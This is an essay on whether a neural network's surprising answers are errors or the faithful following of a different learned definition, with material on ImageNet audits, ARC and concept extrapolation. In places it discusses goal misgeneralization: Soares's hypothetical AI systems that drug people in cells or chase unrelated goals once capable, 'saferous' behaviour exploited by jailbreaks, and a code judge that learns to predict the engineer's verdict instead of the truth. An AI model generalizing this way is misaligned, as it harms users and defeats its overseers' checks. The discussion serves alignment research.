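Other philosophers have tried to explain error through the causal links between symbols and things, but a correlation isn't enough. *Use and usability* (2026) describes a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image. At first the person reaches left for things on the right, and we would say their visual system misrepresents where things are. But their internal states carry as much information about the scene as those of someone without the glasses. If representing something only means correlating with it, we have no basis for calling either person's visual states wrong.

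The American philosopher Jerry Fodor examined a slightly stronger theory, which he called the crude causal theory. According to this theory, as Robert Cummins explains in *Covariance II*, a symbol expresses the property whose instances reliably cause it. Suppose your mental symbol for a horse reliably occurs when you see a horse, and also when you see a cow on a dark night. Under the crude theory, the symbol means "horse or cow on a dark night", so applying it to the cow is correct rather than a mistake. Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because adding an "or" to a symbol's meaning can turn any mistake into a correct answer.

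The reversed-pixel classifier, for example, outputs "cat" for cats with a red corner and dogs with a yellow one. On the crude theory, that is what its "cat" means, so it has never misclassified anything.

Fodor proposed a solution in 1987 and revised it in 1990, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*. His idea, which he called asymmetric dependence, is that mistakes depend on correct uses but not the other way round. *meaning and mental representation 24* (2007), a set of online notes, illustrates this with mice and shrews. If mice didn't cause your "mouse" symbol, shrews wouldn't either, because shrews cause it only by looking like mice. But if you learned to recognise shrews, mice would still cause it. Because the dependence runs in only one direction, the symbol means mouse.

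We can apply the test to a classifier that detects the animal and the corner colour separately, and outputs "cat" for both cats with red corners and dogs with yellow corners. If damage makes the colour detector always register red, the cats still produce "cat" but the dogs produce "dog". If it always registers yellow instead, the dogs still produce "cat" but the cats don't. Each link can hold without the other, so there is no asymmetry, and neither use counts as a mistake under the test.

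If we looked for the asymmetry in the classifier's history, we would count every successful generalisation as an error. The classifier labels yellow-cornered dogs "cat" only because engineers trained it on red-cornered cats, and not the other way round. But its answer to any new photo also depends on the training photos, which don't depend on that answer. This includes correct answers, such as labelling a red-cornered cat it has never seen "cat".

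### What the network is for

Teleological theories explain error through function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes the idea that what a representation means depends on the functions of the systems that produce or use it. On this view, a thing's function is usually what natural selection, or a similar process, selected it for. A heart that doesn't pump is still a heart, but a defective one. Similarly, an internal state can have the function of indicating flies and fail to indicate them.

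In the standard problem case, a frog that snaps at flies also snaps at other small dark things, such as air-gun pellets. If the function of the frog's eye is to detect flies, snapping at a pellet is an error. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* sets out a rival hypothesis, that evolution selected the eye for locating black dots, which helped frogs because the dots were usually flies. On that hypothesis, the eye is working correctly when it locates a pellet. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), which adapts the teleological approach to AI systems, reports Fodor's complaint that functions leave content indeterminate in this way.

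Training has the same effect on a network. Each adjustment to the classifier's weights depended only on how well its answers matched the labels of photos with red corners. The intended definition and the reversed-pixel one give the same answers for those photos, so rewarding good scores alone can't have selected one over the other.

Someone who favours function could reply that selection depends on causes. The people who labelled the photos looked at the animal and ignored the corner. If a cat photo with a yellow corner had turned up, they would have labelled it "cat", and training would have penalised the reversed rule. Likewise, flies kept frogs alive because they were food, not because they were small and dark. This reply gives the verdict most people want, but it relies on the annotators' definition of "cat", so function adds little to the standard set by the people who made or used the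 network.

It may be better to accept the indeterminacy. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* treats it as a defect if a theory allows several contents where science and common sense allow only one. Bergman (2024) argues that teleological theories can accept some indeterminacy, and tries to work out how much. For the classifier, this would mean that "dog" for a yellow-cornered cat is neither correct nor an error in terms of function. The no-error argument would instead make the answer correct.

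Function also depends on history, which is awkward for software. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) discusses Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact duplicate of a person that comes into existence with none of the person's past. Classical teleological theories imply that Swampman's states have no content, because nothing selected them. Similarly, if a random number generator happened to produce the weights of a trained classifier, the resulting network would give all the same answers but have no function that it could fail to perform. *The Concept of Representation in ML* considers the philosopher Nicholas Shea's theory, which relaxes many of the evolutionary requirements, a useful response.

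### Five standards for one classifier

So a network's outputs don't fix a standard by which it could be wrong, and attempts to find one in its causes or its function have either failed or relied on people. The remaining premise is that an output is an error only if it breaks the definition the network itself follows. But people usually judge an output by some other standard. The table applies five of these standards to two classifiers. Both learned from photos with red corners, then answered "dog" for a photo of a cat with a yellow corner. The first reverses its answer whenever the corner is yellow. The second answers correctly for nearly every other photo with a yellow corner.

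| Standard | Reverses consistently | Reverses once |
|---|---|---|
| Designer's intention | error | error |
| Training objective | no verdict | no verdict |
| Model's own rule | correct | error, if the rule is the simple one |
| Common usage | error | error |
| Best inference from the data | depends on what else the learner knows | depends on what else the learner knows |

The designers' intention and common usage agree here because the designers meant "cat" in the usual way. The two would differ if the designers worked for a vet and wanted "cat" to cover only pets. Calling a lion a cat would then be an error by the designers' standard, even though many people call lions big cats.

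The training objective is the score that training is designed to improve. For this classifier, it measures agreement with the labels on the training photos, so it doesn't cover a photo that nobody has labelled. We could extend it to such a photo by asking what label an annotator would have chosen, but that would again rely on common usage. In a game such as CoinRun, a program computes the reward, and it can do so on new levels too. An agent that ignores the moved coin misses the reward, so its behaviour counts as an error under the training objective.

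The two classifiers gave the same answer to the same photo, but they differ when each is judged by its own rule. The premise that error means breaking the model's own definition therefore reasonably describes one kind of error, but there are others. For example, someone who believes that whales are fish, and consistently says so, still makes a mistake in biology.

Ebtekar and colleagues suggest the remaining standard when they discuss image classifiers that tell water birds from land birds by whether there is water in the background. They ask whether this is a failure of the learning algorithm or "genuinely the best inference supported by our training data". Their ideal predictor, $M^q$, makes the question precise. If $M^q$ would avoid the mistake given the same data and background information, a better general-purpose algorithm might avoid it too. If $M^q$ would make the same mistake, the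 mistake isn't a failure of the algorithm. The engineers should then look for information they have that the learner lacks, and find a way to supply it.

For the red-pixel photos, the answer depends on the background information $q$. A predictor with access to the web would find many cats in pictures of every colour and would very probably predict "cat". With only the photos, it would have to weigh $x$ against the slightly longer $x \oplus y$, and a different reference computer could reverse its choice, so it could predict "dog" without reasoning badly.

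Of the five standards, only this one directly distinguishes a bad learner from a poorly informed one, and an engineer needs to know which it is before trying to fix anything. The drawback is that no computer can run $M^q$, so people have to estimate the result.

Ebtekar and colleagues also show why it matters to keep the standards apart. Let $E$ be any condition that holds throughout an AI system's training and stops holding once people start using the system. They define "saferous" as "safe while $E$, dangerous otherwise". A company that trains the system on safe responses has also trained it on saferous ones. Most techniques for *jailbreaking* language models (getting around their safety training) can be seen as introducing such a condition. A system that has learned to be saferous makes no error by its own rule when it gives a dangerous answer, but the answer still fails users who need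 it to be safe.

### The dispute over "misgeneralization"

A disagreement about the term "goal misgeneralization" was about which of these standards the prefix "mis" refers to. In 2023 Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticised the term in a post, *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*. He describes two imaginary AI systems that both tell people jokes, buy them flowers and listen to their troubles during training.

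- One system cares about making people happy, but its concept of happiness differs from ours in extreme cases. When it becomes more capable, it locks everyone in separate cells and pumps them full of opiates.
- The other never had happiness as a goal. It had a mixture of goals, such as getting energy and memory, which happened to balance in a way that pleased people during training. When it becomes more capable, the balance shifts and it spends most of its resources on things that have little to do with happiness.

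Soares thinks "misgeneralization" is misleading for both systems, especially the second, which had no concept of happiness to extend wrongly. Soares compares the second system to primates that became clever enough to invent condoms. Evolution had rewarded them for passing on their genes, but they never had that as a goal, so they didn't misapply it. The two systems also need different fixes. The first system's designers have to make its concept match theirs even in extreme situations, while the second's have to get it to care about a single concept at all.

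Steven Byrnes defended the term "misgeneralization" in the comments. He used "generalization" neutrally, to mean that an agent gets its rewards in some situations and then acts in others. The "mis" expresses the programmer's point of view, since a programmer who says her software did the wrong thing is comparing what it did with what she intended. Another commenter replied that "misgeneralization" still suggests a natural, correct way to generalise, and proposed "malgeneralization" for an outcome that the programmer dislikes but that isn't incorrect. Byrnes was open to alternatives but not convinced, and the commenter conceded that people might take the new word to be short for "malicious generalization".

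Others judged by the training objective instead. One argued that an agent rewarded for making people happy does well by that objective even if it does so with heroin. On this view, the designers *misspecified* what they wanted, and only the second system misgeneralises. Another commenter pointed out that this depends on whether drugged people in cells really are happy. A co-author of the CoinRun paper quoted its formal definition but admitted that it has flaws. One is that extending a reward function beyond the situations met in training is "generally sketchy".

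Byrnes is right that programmers talk this way, and nobody misunderstands them. The objection behind the term "malgeneralization" is also sound, because the examples alone do not make one continuation correct. Most of the disagreement disappears if people say which standard they are using. For example, an agent that runs past the coin generalises wrongly by the programmer's standard but may still generalise consistently by its own.

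Soares's distinction holds whichever word people use. The first system has adopted a stable definition of happiness, so we can ask whether a particular action violates it. The second has no single definition to check an action against. One commenter doubted that this is more than a difference of degree, arguing that whether a system has one clean goal or many fragments depends on the concepts we use to describe it. That may be true, but a difference of degree can still affect what a designer should do.

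### When the intended definition is unsettled

The programmer's standard works only if the programmer's plan covers the case, and audits of ImageNet show that sometimes the plan doesn't. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photos that researchers use to train and compare image classifiers. Its best-known version has 1,000 classes and a validation set of 50,000 photos, each with one official label.

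Some of those labels are wrong. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to find suspicious labels in ten popular datasets and asked people to check them. They estimated that at least 6% of the labels in the ImageNet validation set are errors. Labels like these can cause a network's correct output to be marked wrong, but the intended definition is still clear.

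In other cases the problem is how the classes are defined. ImageNet has separate classes called "sunglass" and "sunglasses". Luccioni and Rolnick (2022), in *Bugs in the Data*, worked with ecologists to examine all 13,450 validation photos from the 269 classes of wild animals. They found that 12% of the photos had the wrong label, rising to more than 90% in some classes, and that many classes were poorly defined or overlapped. If a photo belongs to two overlapping classes, either label is correct, even though ImageNet gives it only one.

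For *Are We Done with ImageNet?* (2020), Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues collected new human labels for ImageNet's validation photos, allowing more than one label per photo. The best classifiers agreed with the new labels more often than the original labels did. So some answers that counted as errors under the original labels described the photos better than those labels did.

In *When Does Dough Become a Bagel?* (2022), Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues reviewed every remaining mistake that a few leading classifiers made on a version of the ImageNet test that accepts several labels. They found that nearly half of these supposed mistakes were not mistakes. Others were obvious errors, and the researchers collected 68 of these into a separate test called ImageNet-Major.

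A later audit, *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024), again found overlapping and ambiguous classes. It also reported differences between the training and validation photos of the same class. A network that learned exactly what the training photos of such a class show could therefore have its outputs on the validation photos counted as errors.

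Classes like "sunglass" and "sunglasses" give the no-error argument some support, because the designers' intention doesn't decide between the two answers. The argument doesn't extend to the obvious mistakes that Vasudevan and colleagues found. It may be unclear when dough becomes a bagel, but labelling a bagel as a truck is still an error, because an unclear boundary doesn't make every case unclear.

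## Tests that separate a failure from a different definition

An answer that is wrong by the designers' standard may still follow the network's own definition. If it does, the network's other answers should fit that definition too, and they shouldn't change when someone alters details that are irrelevant to it. The definition should also predict answers that nobody has seen yet, and people should be able to describe it without listing cases.

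Some failures are stable, predictable and easy to describe. A broken classifier that answers "dog" to everything is all three, but it gets every cat in its training photos wrong, so it hasn't found another definition that fits those photos. An evaluator therefore has to check the proposed definition against the training examples as well as the new ones.

### One hundred yellow corners

The numbers in this example are invented. A classifier has learned from cat and dog photos that all have a red corner pixel, and it names the animal correctly in 96% of held-out photos of the same kind. An evaluator collects 100 photos with yellow corners, 48 of cats and 52 of dogs, and counts the reversed answers ("dog" for a cat, or "cat" for a dog).

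Suppose the classifier reverses 97 of them. A coin would do this about once in $7.6 \times 10^{24}$ attempts, so guessing isn't a serious explanation. The rule "name the animal, then reverse the answer" fits all but three, which is about as many exceptions as we'd expect, because the classifier misreads about 4% of animals anyway. If it misreads a cat as a dog and then reverses its answer, it outputs "cat", which looks correct. The evaluator can check this by painting those three corners red. If the classifier now gets the three animals wrong, it was reversing its answers for them too.

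Painting the yellow corners red is also worthwhile, because photos with yellow corners might come from a different camera, and the classifier might be reacting to that camera's colours. If changing that one pixel restores the usual answers, the pixel caused the unusual ones.

If the classifier reverses 52 answers, the total is almost useless, because a coin would reverse at least that many about 38% of the time. It helps more to check which answers were reversed. If they are exactly the answers for the 52 dogs, the classifier calls everything a cat when the corner is yellow, which is as clear a definition as reversal. If they are the answers for 25 cats and 27 dogs with no obvious pattern, a coin describes them better.

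The classifier might still follow a pattern that the evaluator has missed, such as reversing its answer whenever the animal faces left. An ordinary classifier gives the same answer every time it receives the same photo, so repeating the test doesn't measure stability. A better check is to shift each photo by a pixel or brighten it slightly. If the answers flip back and forth, the classifier probably has no stable definition in terms that people could use.

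If it reverses only 4, the yellow corner has made no visible difference, since the classifier gets about 4% of photos wrong anyway. It is probably following the intended definition and making occasional errors. But if all four photos show black cats, the evaluator should test it on more photos of black cats, because a definition of "cat" that excludes black ones would fit the training photos if none of them showed a black cat.

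We can measure roughly how much of the result each rule captures. Recording 100 answers one at a time, as reversed or not reversed, takes 100 bits. If we have a rule, we only need to pick out the exceptions:

| Reversed answers | Rule | Bits to pick out the exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| 97 | Reverse the answer | 17 |
| 52 | Reverse the answer | 96 |
| 4 | Name the animal | 22 |

For 52 reversed answers, the rule saves almost nothing. If those answers are for exactly the dog photos, however, "call everything a cat" has no exceptions. Any set of 100 answers fits some rule, so the evaluator should write the rule down and then test it on 100 new photos.

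### Blue corners

It is still unclear what triggers the reversal, even with 97 reversed answers. A computer stores a colour as three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. Yellow is red and green at full strength. At least four rules fit both the training photos and the yellow corners, and the table shows whether each rule reverses the answer.

| Rule | Red | Yellow | Blue | Green | Black |
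|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse unless the corner is red | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Reverse if the corner is yellow | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Reverse if the green value is above 128 | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Reverse if the green or blue value is above 128 | no | yes | yes | yes | no |

Suppose the classifier also reverses 95 of 100 photos with blue corners. That eliminates the two middle rules. The first and last rules still fit, and testing photos with black corners would distinguish them. If the classifier reverses those photos too, the next question might be how dark a red can be and still count as red.

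A program could try all $256^3 = 16{,}777{,}216$ possible colours for one corner pixel of a photo. This would show how the classifier responds to each colour when the rest of the photo stays the same. The results might differ if the opposite corner were yellow, and there are too many combinations of pixels to test them all.

The evaluator has to stop testing while some rival rules remain, and needs a reason for ignoring them. One option is to ignore rules that are much longer than the best one, as Hernández-Orallo does with the tolerance for unquestionable items. Another is to ignore differences that won't matter in use, such as how the classifier treats purple corners if no camera produces them.

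### Finding separating inputs in advance

The evaluator in this example knew that the corner pixel mattered, but usually nobody knows which feature to change. In an old and probably untrue story, the army trained a network to find tanks hidden in a forest. The photos with tanks were all taken in one kind of weather and the photos without tanks were all taken in another, so the network learned to recognise the weather.

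Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, a page on a reference website about AI alignment, uses this story to describe a skill the network lacked. A person looking at the labelled photos might notice that they fit several categories, such as tanks, sunny days and bright pictures, a situation Arbital calls an ambiguous induction. The person could then ask which was meant, or make new pictures to tell the categories apart.

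Asking users about borderline cases is not enough to reveal that a network has learned the wrong definition. Suppose a network identifies tanks by brightness, and its exact threshold is set by having users label random patterns of medium brightness as "tank" or "not a tank". The users, who don't know what the patterns are for, answer "not a tank" every time. The network then counts only very bright pictures as tanks, and the users never learn that it is using the wrong definition. To avoid this, the network has to detect that a second definition also fits the photos.

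Arbital suggests several tests, without claiming that any of them works. One is to block the concept the network has learned and see whether the network can learn a different one from the same labels. Another is to generate random examples of the learned concept and check whether they differ from the real training examples. If a network trained to recognise tanks had learned to recognise brightness instead, random bright pictures would mostly contain no tanks, which would suggest that the learned concept is missing something.

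Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, in *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, turned the story into an experiment by training an image classifier on photos of tanks on bright days and forests on dark days. It separated the training photos perfectly but did badly on new photos where brightness and tanks were less closely correlated. Their algorithm used these new photos, without labels, to produce a second classifier that also fit the original labels. They then looked for the photos on which the two classifiers disagreed most. Two such photos were enough for a person to see that one classifier had learned brightness and the other tanks.

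An evaluator would want a list of separating inputs like this, which nobody had to think of. But Leask and colleagues wrote the post for their company, Aligned AI, and it doesn't give accuracy figures or describe the algorithm. It shows only that the approach worked on one dataset where the researchers already knew both definitions.

Armstrong calls the general problem concept extrapolation, or extending a concept sensibly to situations unlike those in which someone defined it. According to *What is Aligned AI / Stuart Armstrong working on?*, the plan is to keep every extension consistent with the training data and then choose a safe one. The first test case was a set of photos in which lions always appear in the desert and huskies in the snow. A learner should produce both an animal classifier and a background classifier from these photos. The two would label a photo of a husky in the desert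 differently.

A learner can't keep every extension in practice, because there are far too many. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong explains how new data can narrow the list. In one training set, each image shows a handwritten 0 above another 0, labelled "zero", or a 1 above another 1, labelled "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but each curve of each digit also predicts the label, so there are hundreds of possible definitions. If the learner then receives unlabelled images with a 0 above a 1, it can tell that the top and bottom digits vary separately. If it instead receives digits whose left half comes from a 0 and whose right half comes from a 1, it should treat the left and right halves as the separate features.

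A learner can use unlabelled data to find which rival definitions are worth asking about, but only if the data includes inputs that those definitions would label differently. If every unlabelled photo also has a red corner, the data gives the learner no evidence that the corner matters.

The interviewer, Daniel Filan, raised a version of Goodman's riddle. The Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions, gets longer almost every day, so any concept could in principle reverse its meaning when the chain reaches a certain length. Someone who wants a high bank balance today might want a low one after that point. Armstrong replied that a learner should ignore such sudden reversals unless there is some hint of them in the evidence, and that people can easily tell which changes are irrelevant. This is good practical advice, but it relies on human judgement to decide which rival definitions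 to take seriously, much as Goodman relied on the history of people's predictions.

### When several networks agree

A simpler way to look for ambiguity is to train several networks that differ only in their random seeds, as D'Amour and colleagues did, and find inputs on which they disagree. Inputs on which they all agree may still be ambiguous.

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, show why that is a mistake. They trained a group of networks to calculate $1/r^2$ from a point's position, where $r$ is its distance from the centre, then tested them at greater distances than any in the training data. The answers were badly wrong, but the networks' disagreement with one another was only 9% as large as their error, a result the paper calls "consensus without competence". Networks of this common type build curves out of straight pieces and continue in a straight line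 outside the training range, and these networks all continued in the same direction.

The networks all followed roughly the same alternative definition rather than failing at random. That definition fits the training data closely but differs from the intended one on inputs farther from that data. Comparing networks with one another can't reveal a definition they share.

In another of their experiments, six networks disagreed more about test points whose answers could be worked out than about points whose answers couldn't. The target was $\sin(x^2+y^2)$, a wave that repeats. For 56.3% of the distant test points, the training data covered the same stage of the wave's cycle, so anyone who knew that the wave repeats could work out the answer. For the other 43.7%, knowing this and having the training data wasn't enough. Disagreement was 0.78 for the first group and 0.57 for the second. The first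 group was also farther from the training data on average, so a detector that flags distant inputs would have picked out the wrong points too.

A search program found the exact formula from the training points when the researchers included the sine function among its building blocks, but failed when they removed it. So whether an input counts as settled depends on which definitions the learner can consider.

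### Does a model follow the rule it states?

Language models allow a further test because they can describe their own rules. Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, used number sequences with more than one valid continuation. The sequence 7, 11, 15 continues with 19 if the rule is $4x+3$, starting from $x=1$. Another rule in their collection multiplies $x$ by 3 and then sets the last two binary digits of the result to 1. Starting from $x=2$, this rule also produces 7, 11, 15, but the next number is 15 again.

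The researchers gave each model the list of possible rules and eight worked examples. They asked for the next number in one conversation and for the rule, written as a short computer function, in a separate one. The two answers are consistent if the stated rule produces both the given numbers and the model's continuation. A model that answers 15 has followed a different definition if it gives the second rule, but its answers are inconsistent if it gives $4x+3$.

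| Model | Consistent answers | Expected if it chose at random among valid answers |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 67% | 9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 75% | 10% |
| GPT-4 | 82% | 15% |

Telling the models to choose at random between possible rules made little difference. These models are very old, but the results show that a model can consistently apply one rule to an ambiguous sequence across separate conversations.

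The models were consistent partly because Bartsch and colleagues had them always output the most likely token. In text-davinci-003, the valid alternatives nearly always had a higher probability than every invalid number. With ordinary random sampling, the model would sometimes have given one of those alternatives. The two older models overestimated their own consistency, and GPT-4 underestimated it.

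### Potemkin understanding

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, apply a similar idea to ordinary concepts. They argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand a concept in only a few consistent ways. For example, a student who wrongly believes that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A small number of well-chosen questions can therefore rule out all of these misunderstandings. Those questions are separating inputs for the definitions people are likely to adopt. If language models adopt other definitions, they can pass the exam without sharing the concept. The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages Potemkin is said to have built to impress visitors.

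"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model had given a correct definition, the researchers asked it to recognise examples, produce them and edit them. The models got about 28% of the recognition questions wrong, where guessing would give 50%. They failed 40% of the production tasks and the same share of the editing tasks.

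Mancoridis and colleagues then tested whether the models used a slightly different but consistent definition of each concept, or conflicting definitions. They told each model to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate conversation whether its own text was an example. The incoherence score is 0 if the model's answer always matches what it was told to produce, and 1 if it matches no more often than chance.

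| Model | Recognition failures (1 = chance) | Incoherence (1 = chance) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.04 |

The researchers conclude that the failures reflect deeper incoherence as well as wrong ideas. That is a fair description of GPT-4o, which contradicted itself about 32% of the time, but it fits DeepSeek-R1 much less well. DeepSeek-R1 made almost as many recognition mistakes, but its judgments contradicted only 2% of its own examples, as one would expect from a stable definition that differs from the intended one.

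But self-agreement is only weak evidence for such a definition. A model may choose easy examples when it writes its own, and the result depends on the test. In a second procedure, models wrote new questions on a topic, answered them and then graded the answers. OpenAI's o3-mini, which had an incoherence score of only 0.03, gave an unexpected grade about a third of the time. To show that DeepSeek-R1 had a different definition of slant rhyme, someone would have to write that definition down and use it to predict the model's mistakes. All these models are well behind current ones.

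Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, came closer to that by having models write their rules as programs. They used the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Five leading models from earlier in 2026 solved between 63% and 89% of 400 ARC puzzles in the usual way. The researchers also asked each model for five other things:

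- a program that carries out the rule
- a judgement on whether five new pairs follow it
- a new pair that follows it
- a correction to a faulty pair
- a starting grid that would produce a given result

The models did all five correctly for only 21% to 58% of the puzzles. The puzzles they passed also varied between runs. GPT-5.4 passed 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 in both.

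The most useful result comes from puzzles where a model's program gave the right output on every original example, including the test grid. The researchers compared each program's output with the model's other answers. The programs matched 99.1% of the correct answers, which is unsurprising because both follow the official rule. They matched only 21.1% of the wrong answers, so most of the mistakes did not come from applying the rule the model had written down.

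For 21.1% of the wrong answers, the program fits every original example but supports the answer that the official rule makes wrong, so it must express a different definition. These answers are at least compatible with a model consistently following another rule, though some of the agreement will be luck, because judging a pair is a yes-or-no question. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that several rules can fit an ARC puzzle, and that a pair marked invalid may follow one of them.

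In one puzzle, each example is a three-by-three grid, and the position of a grey cell determines the colour of its row. Two groups of programmers had written software to generate more examples. One group kept to three-by-three grids, while the other allowed wider grids and divided each row into three regions. Both versions fit the original examples, but a solver would have little reason to guess the wider one. When the researchers tested the models' programs on the second group's examples for all the puzzles, accuracy fell to about 3%. Most of that drop comes from the change in the puzzles, so it is weak evidence about the models' ability.

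*ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) reduces this uncertainty by using puzzles that the researchers had checked by hand to make sure the examples pointed to a single rule. The models still often failed to apply a rule consistently to several test grids. The share of puzzles counted as solved fell steadily as the researchers required more correct answers per puzzle. That share would hardly fall if a model either had the rule and always applied it accurately, or didn't have it at all. The inconsistent answers look like failures of execution, although the researchers could only rule out the alternative rules they thought of.

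### Looking inside the network

All of these tests rely on outputs, but examining the network itself might show which definition it follows. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find the algorithm a network carries out and the parts that carry it out. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the field's usual standards lead to a single answer. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data can determine it uniquely, and they asked whether explanations of networks are identifiable in the same sense.

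Their main example is a tiny network that computes exclusive or, the operation behind the reversed-pixel rule. It has two inputs, two layers of three units and one output, so the researchers could check every possibility. There are several ways to compute $x \oplus y$, including "$x$ or $y$, but not both" and "$x$ without $y$, or $y$ without $x$".

The researchers first looked for circuits, parts of the network that can do the whole job alone, and found 85 that gave every answer correctly. For each circuit, they counted the ways to interpret its units as logical operations that are consistent with its activity, and found 536 on average. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that match them. Both algorithms matched perfectly, in 159 different ways altogether. They tested these matches by changing parts of the network, as in causal abstraction,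 which is a demanding standard.

The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. When the researchers widened each layer from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network to do several tasks at once reduced the number, but not to one. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

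All algorithms for XOR give the same output for any given $x$ and $y$, so they are different ways of carrying out one definition. An evaluator who only wants to know whether a classifier reverses its answers for yellow corners doesn't have to work out which algorithm it uses.

The problem is more serious for exceptions. If the classifier fails to reverse three photos, we would like to know whether some part of it departed from its normal function. But the 536 interpretations differ on what each part's normal function is. The circuits can also conflict with each other, because the researchers counted a circuit as perfect if it was right on the test data, and two such circuits may give different outputs on other inputs.

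Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models might behave differently from their tiny networks, but want evidence that they do. They also discuss the pragmatic reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets people predict and control what a network does, which seems right for this purpose. When Li and Webb swapped a network's internal activity, the answer changed as predicted. That was good evidence about which rule the network was using, even if other descriptions of its parts were possible. Looking inside a network can support a proposed definition and suggest new inputs that would separate it from its rivals, but researchers still have to compare them.

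### When the training environment is ambiguous

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a result about agents that learn by pursuing an objective, a score that training rewards. Let $S$ be the set of situations available for training. For an objective $U$ and a situation $\sigma$, let $\Pi^*_\sigma(U)$ be the set of policies, or ways of behaving, that score as high as possible. The training environment is ambiguous between $U$ and another objective $\tilde U$ if

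$$\Pi^*_\sigma(U) = \Pi^*_\sigma(\tilde U) \quad \text{for every } \sigma \text{ in } S.$$

In every CoinRun training level, the best way to reach the coin was also the best way to reach the right-hand end.

Suppose that the training method could produce any agent that behaves optimally throughout $S$, and that in some new situation the best behaviour for $\tilde U$ is very bad for $U$. By the lemma, the method may then produce an agent that pursues $\tilde U$ in new situations, because such an agent behaves perfectly in training and the method does not exclude it.

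The lemma shows that such an agent is possible, but not that it is likely. Real training methods aren't equally likely to produce every agent that does well. Their inductive biases may favour the intended objective or the other one. The lemma does rule out a guarantee based only on good behaviour in training.

Separating inputs may not solve the problem in one of their examples, where developers train an AI system to judge whether computer code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. Even if all the labels are right, the system could learn to predict either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say. These definitions differ on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice, but the engineer can't mark the system's answers on such code without knowing which are right. Evaluators could get around this by testing the system on code in which they have planted subtle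 flaws, though this only covers the kinds of flaw that someone knows how to plant.

Friedl and colleagues also define goal misgeneralisation as doing well in training but, in new situations, doing very badly by $U$ and as well as possible by some other objective. Taken literally, the last condition excludes nothing, because an objective that gives every action the same score makes all behaviour optimal, including random actions. To separate a competent agent with the wrong goal from one that has stopped working, we also have to require that we can describe the other objective and use it to predict what the agent does next.

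### What odd errors show about ability

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that a bizarre mistake doesn't prove that an AI system understands nothing, though people often treat it as proof. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. Because there are very many kinds of goal and environment, and no neutral way to weigh them against one another, they deny that we can rank all intelligent systems on a single scale. They call an intelligence strange if its strengths and weaknesses don't follow the human pattern.

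On this view, a system that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle has a blind spot but may still be very capable in general. An optical illusion can fool nearly everyone, and nobody takes that as evidence that humans lack general intelligence. Likewise, a machine may score high on an IQ test without having the broader abilities that go with a high score in people.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel use the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues as their main example. They argue that a classifier fooled by an altered photo is still responding consistently, and even reasonably. The experiments support the claim of consistency better than the claim of reasonableness, because some of the features the classifier uses may be artefacts, as Buckner suggests.

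Their conclusion is about odd errors on their own. A large collection of errors can be evidence of limited ability, especially if it covers the tasks that people want done. A classifier can also follow a consistent definition without being useful. The reversed-pixel classifier recognises the animals well, but a vet whose camera produces yellow corners would get the wrong answer for nearly every patient.

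### What an evaluator should report

A report of an unexpected answer should allow a reader to judge whether the network failed or followed another definition. For that, the evaluator has to state the intended definition, the rivals considered, the inputs that separate them and the pattern of answers. For the invented classifier, the report could look like this:

| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| Intended definition | "Cat" for cats and "dog" for dogs, whatever the colour of the corner |
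| Rivals considered | Reverse unless the corner is red; reverse only if it is yellow; call everything a cat unless it is red |
| Separating inputs | 100 photos with yellow corners and 100 with blue ones, all tested again with the corner painted red |
| Pattern of answers | 97 reversed for yellow and 95 for blue, among both cats and dogs; usual answers when the corner is red |

Readers need the intended definition to know which standard the evaluator used to call an answer wrong. If the designers never decided about a case, the evaluator should say so in the report. The list of rival definitions shows what the tests could have found. Someone has to propose each rival, just as the inductive bias probe requires a proposed world model, and a reader may think of one that the evaluator missed. Here, none of the photos would separate "reverse unless the corner is red" from "reverse if the green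 or blue value is above 128".

The pattern should include individual answers, or at least totals for each kind of input. An ordinary accuracy score would show only that the classifier labelled 3% of the photos with yellow corners correctly, which looks like a complete failure. With the full pattern, an engineer could see that swapping the two labels whenever the corner is yellow would raise the score on those photos to 97%.
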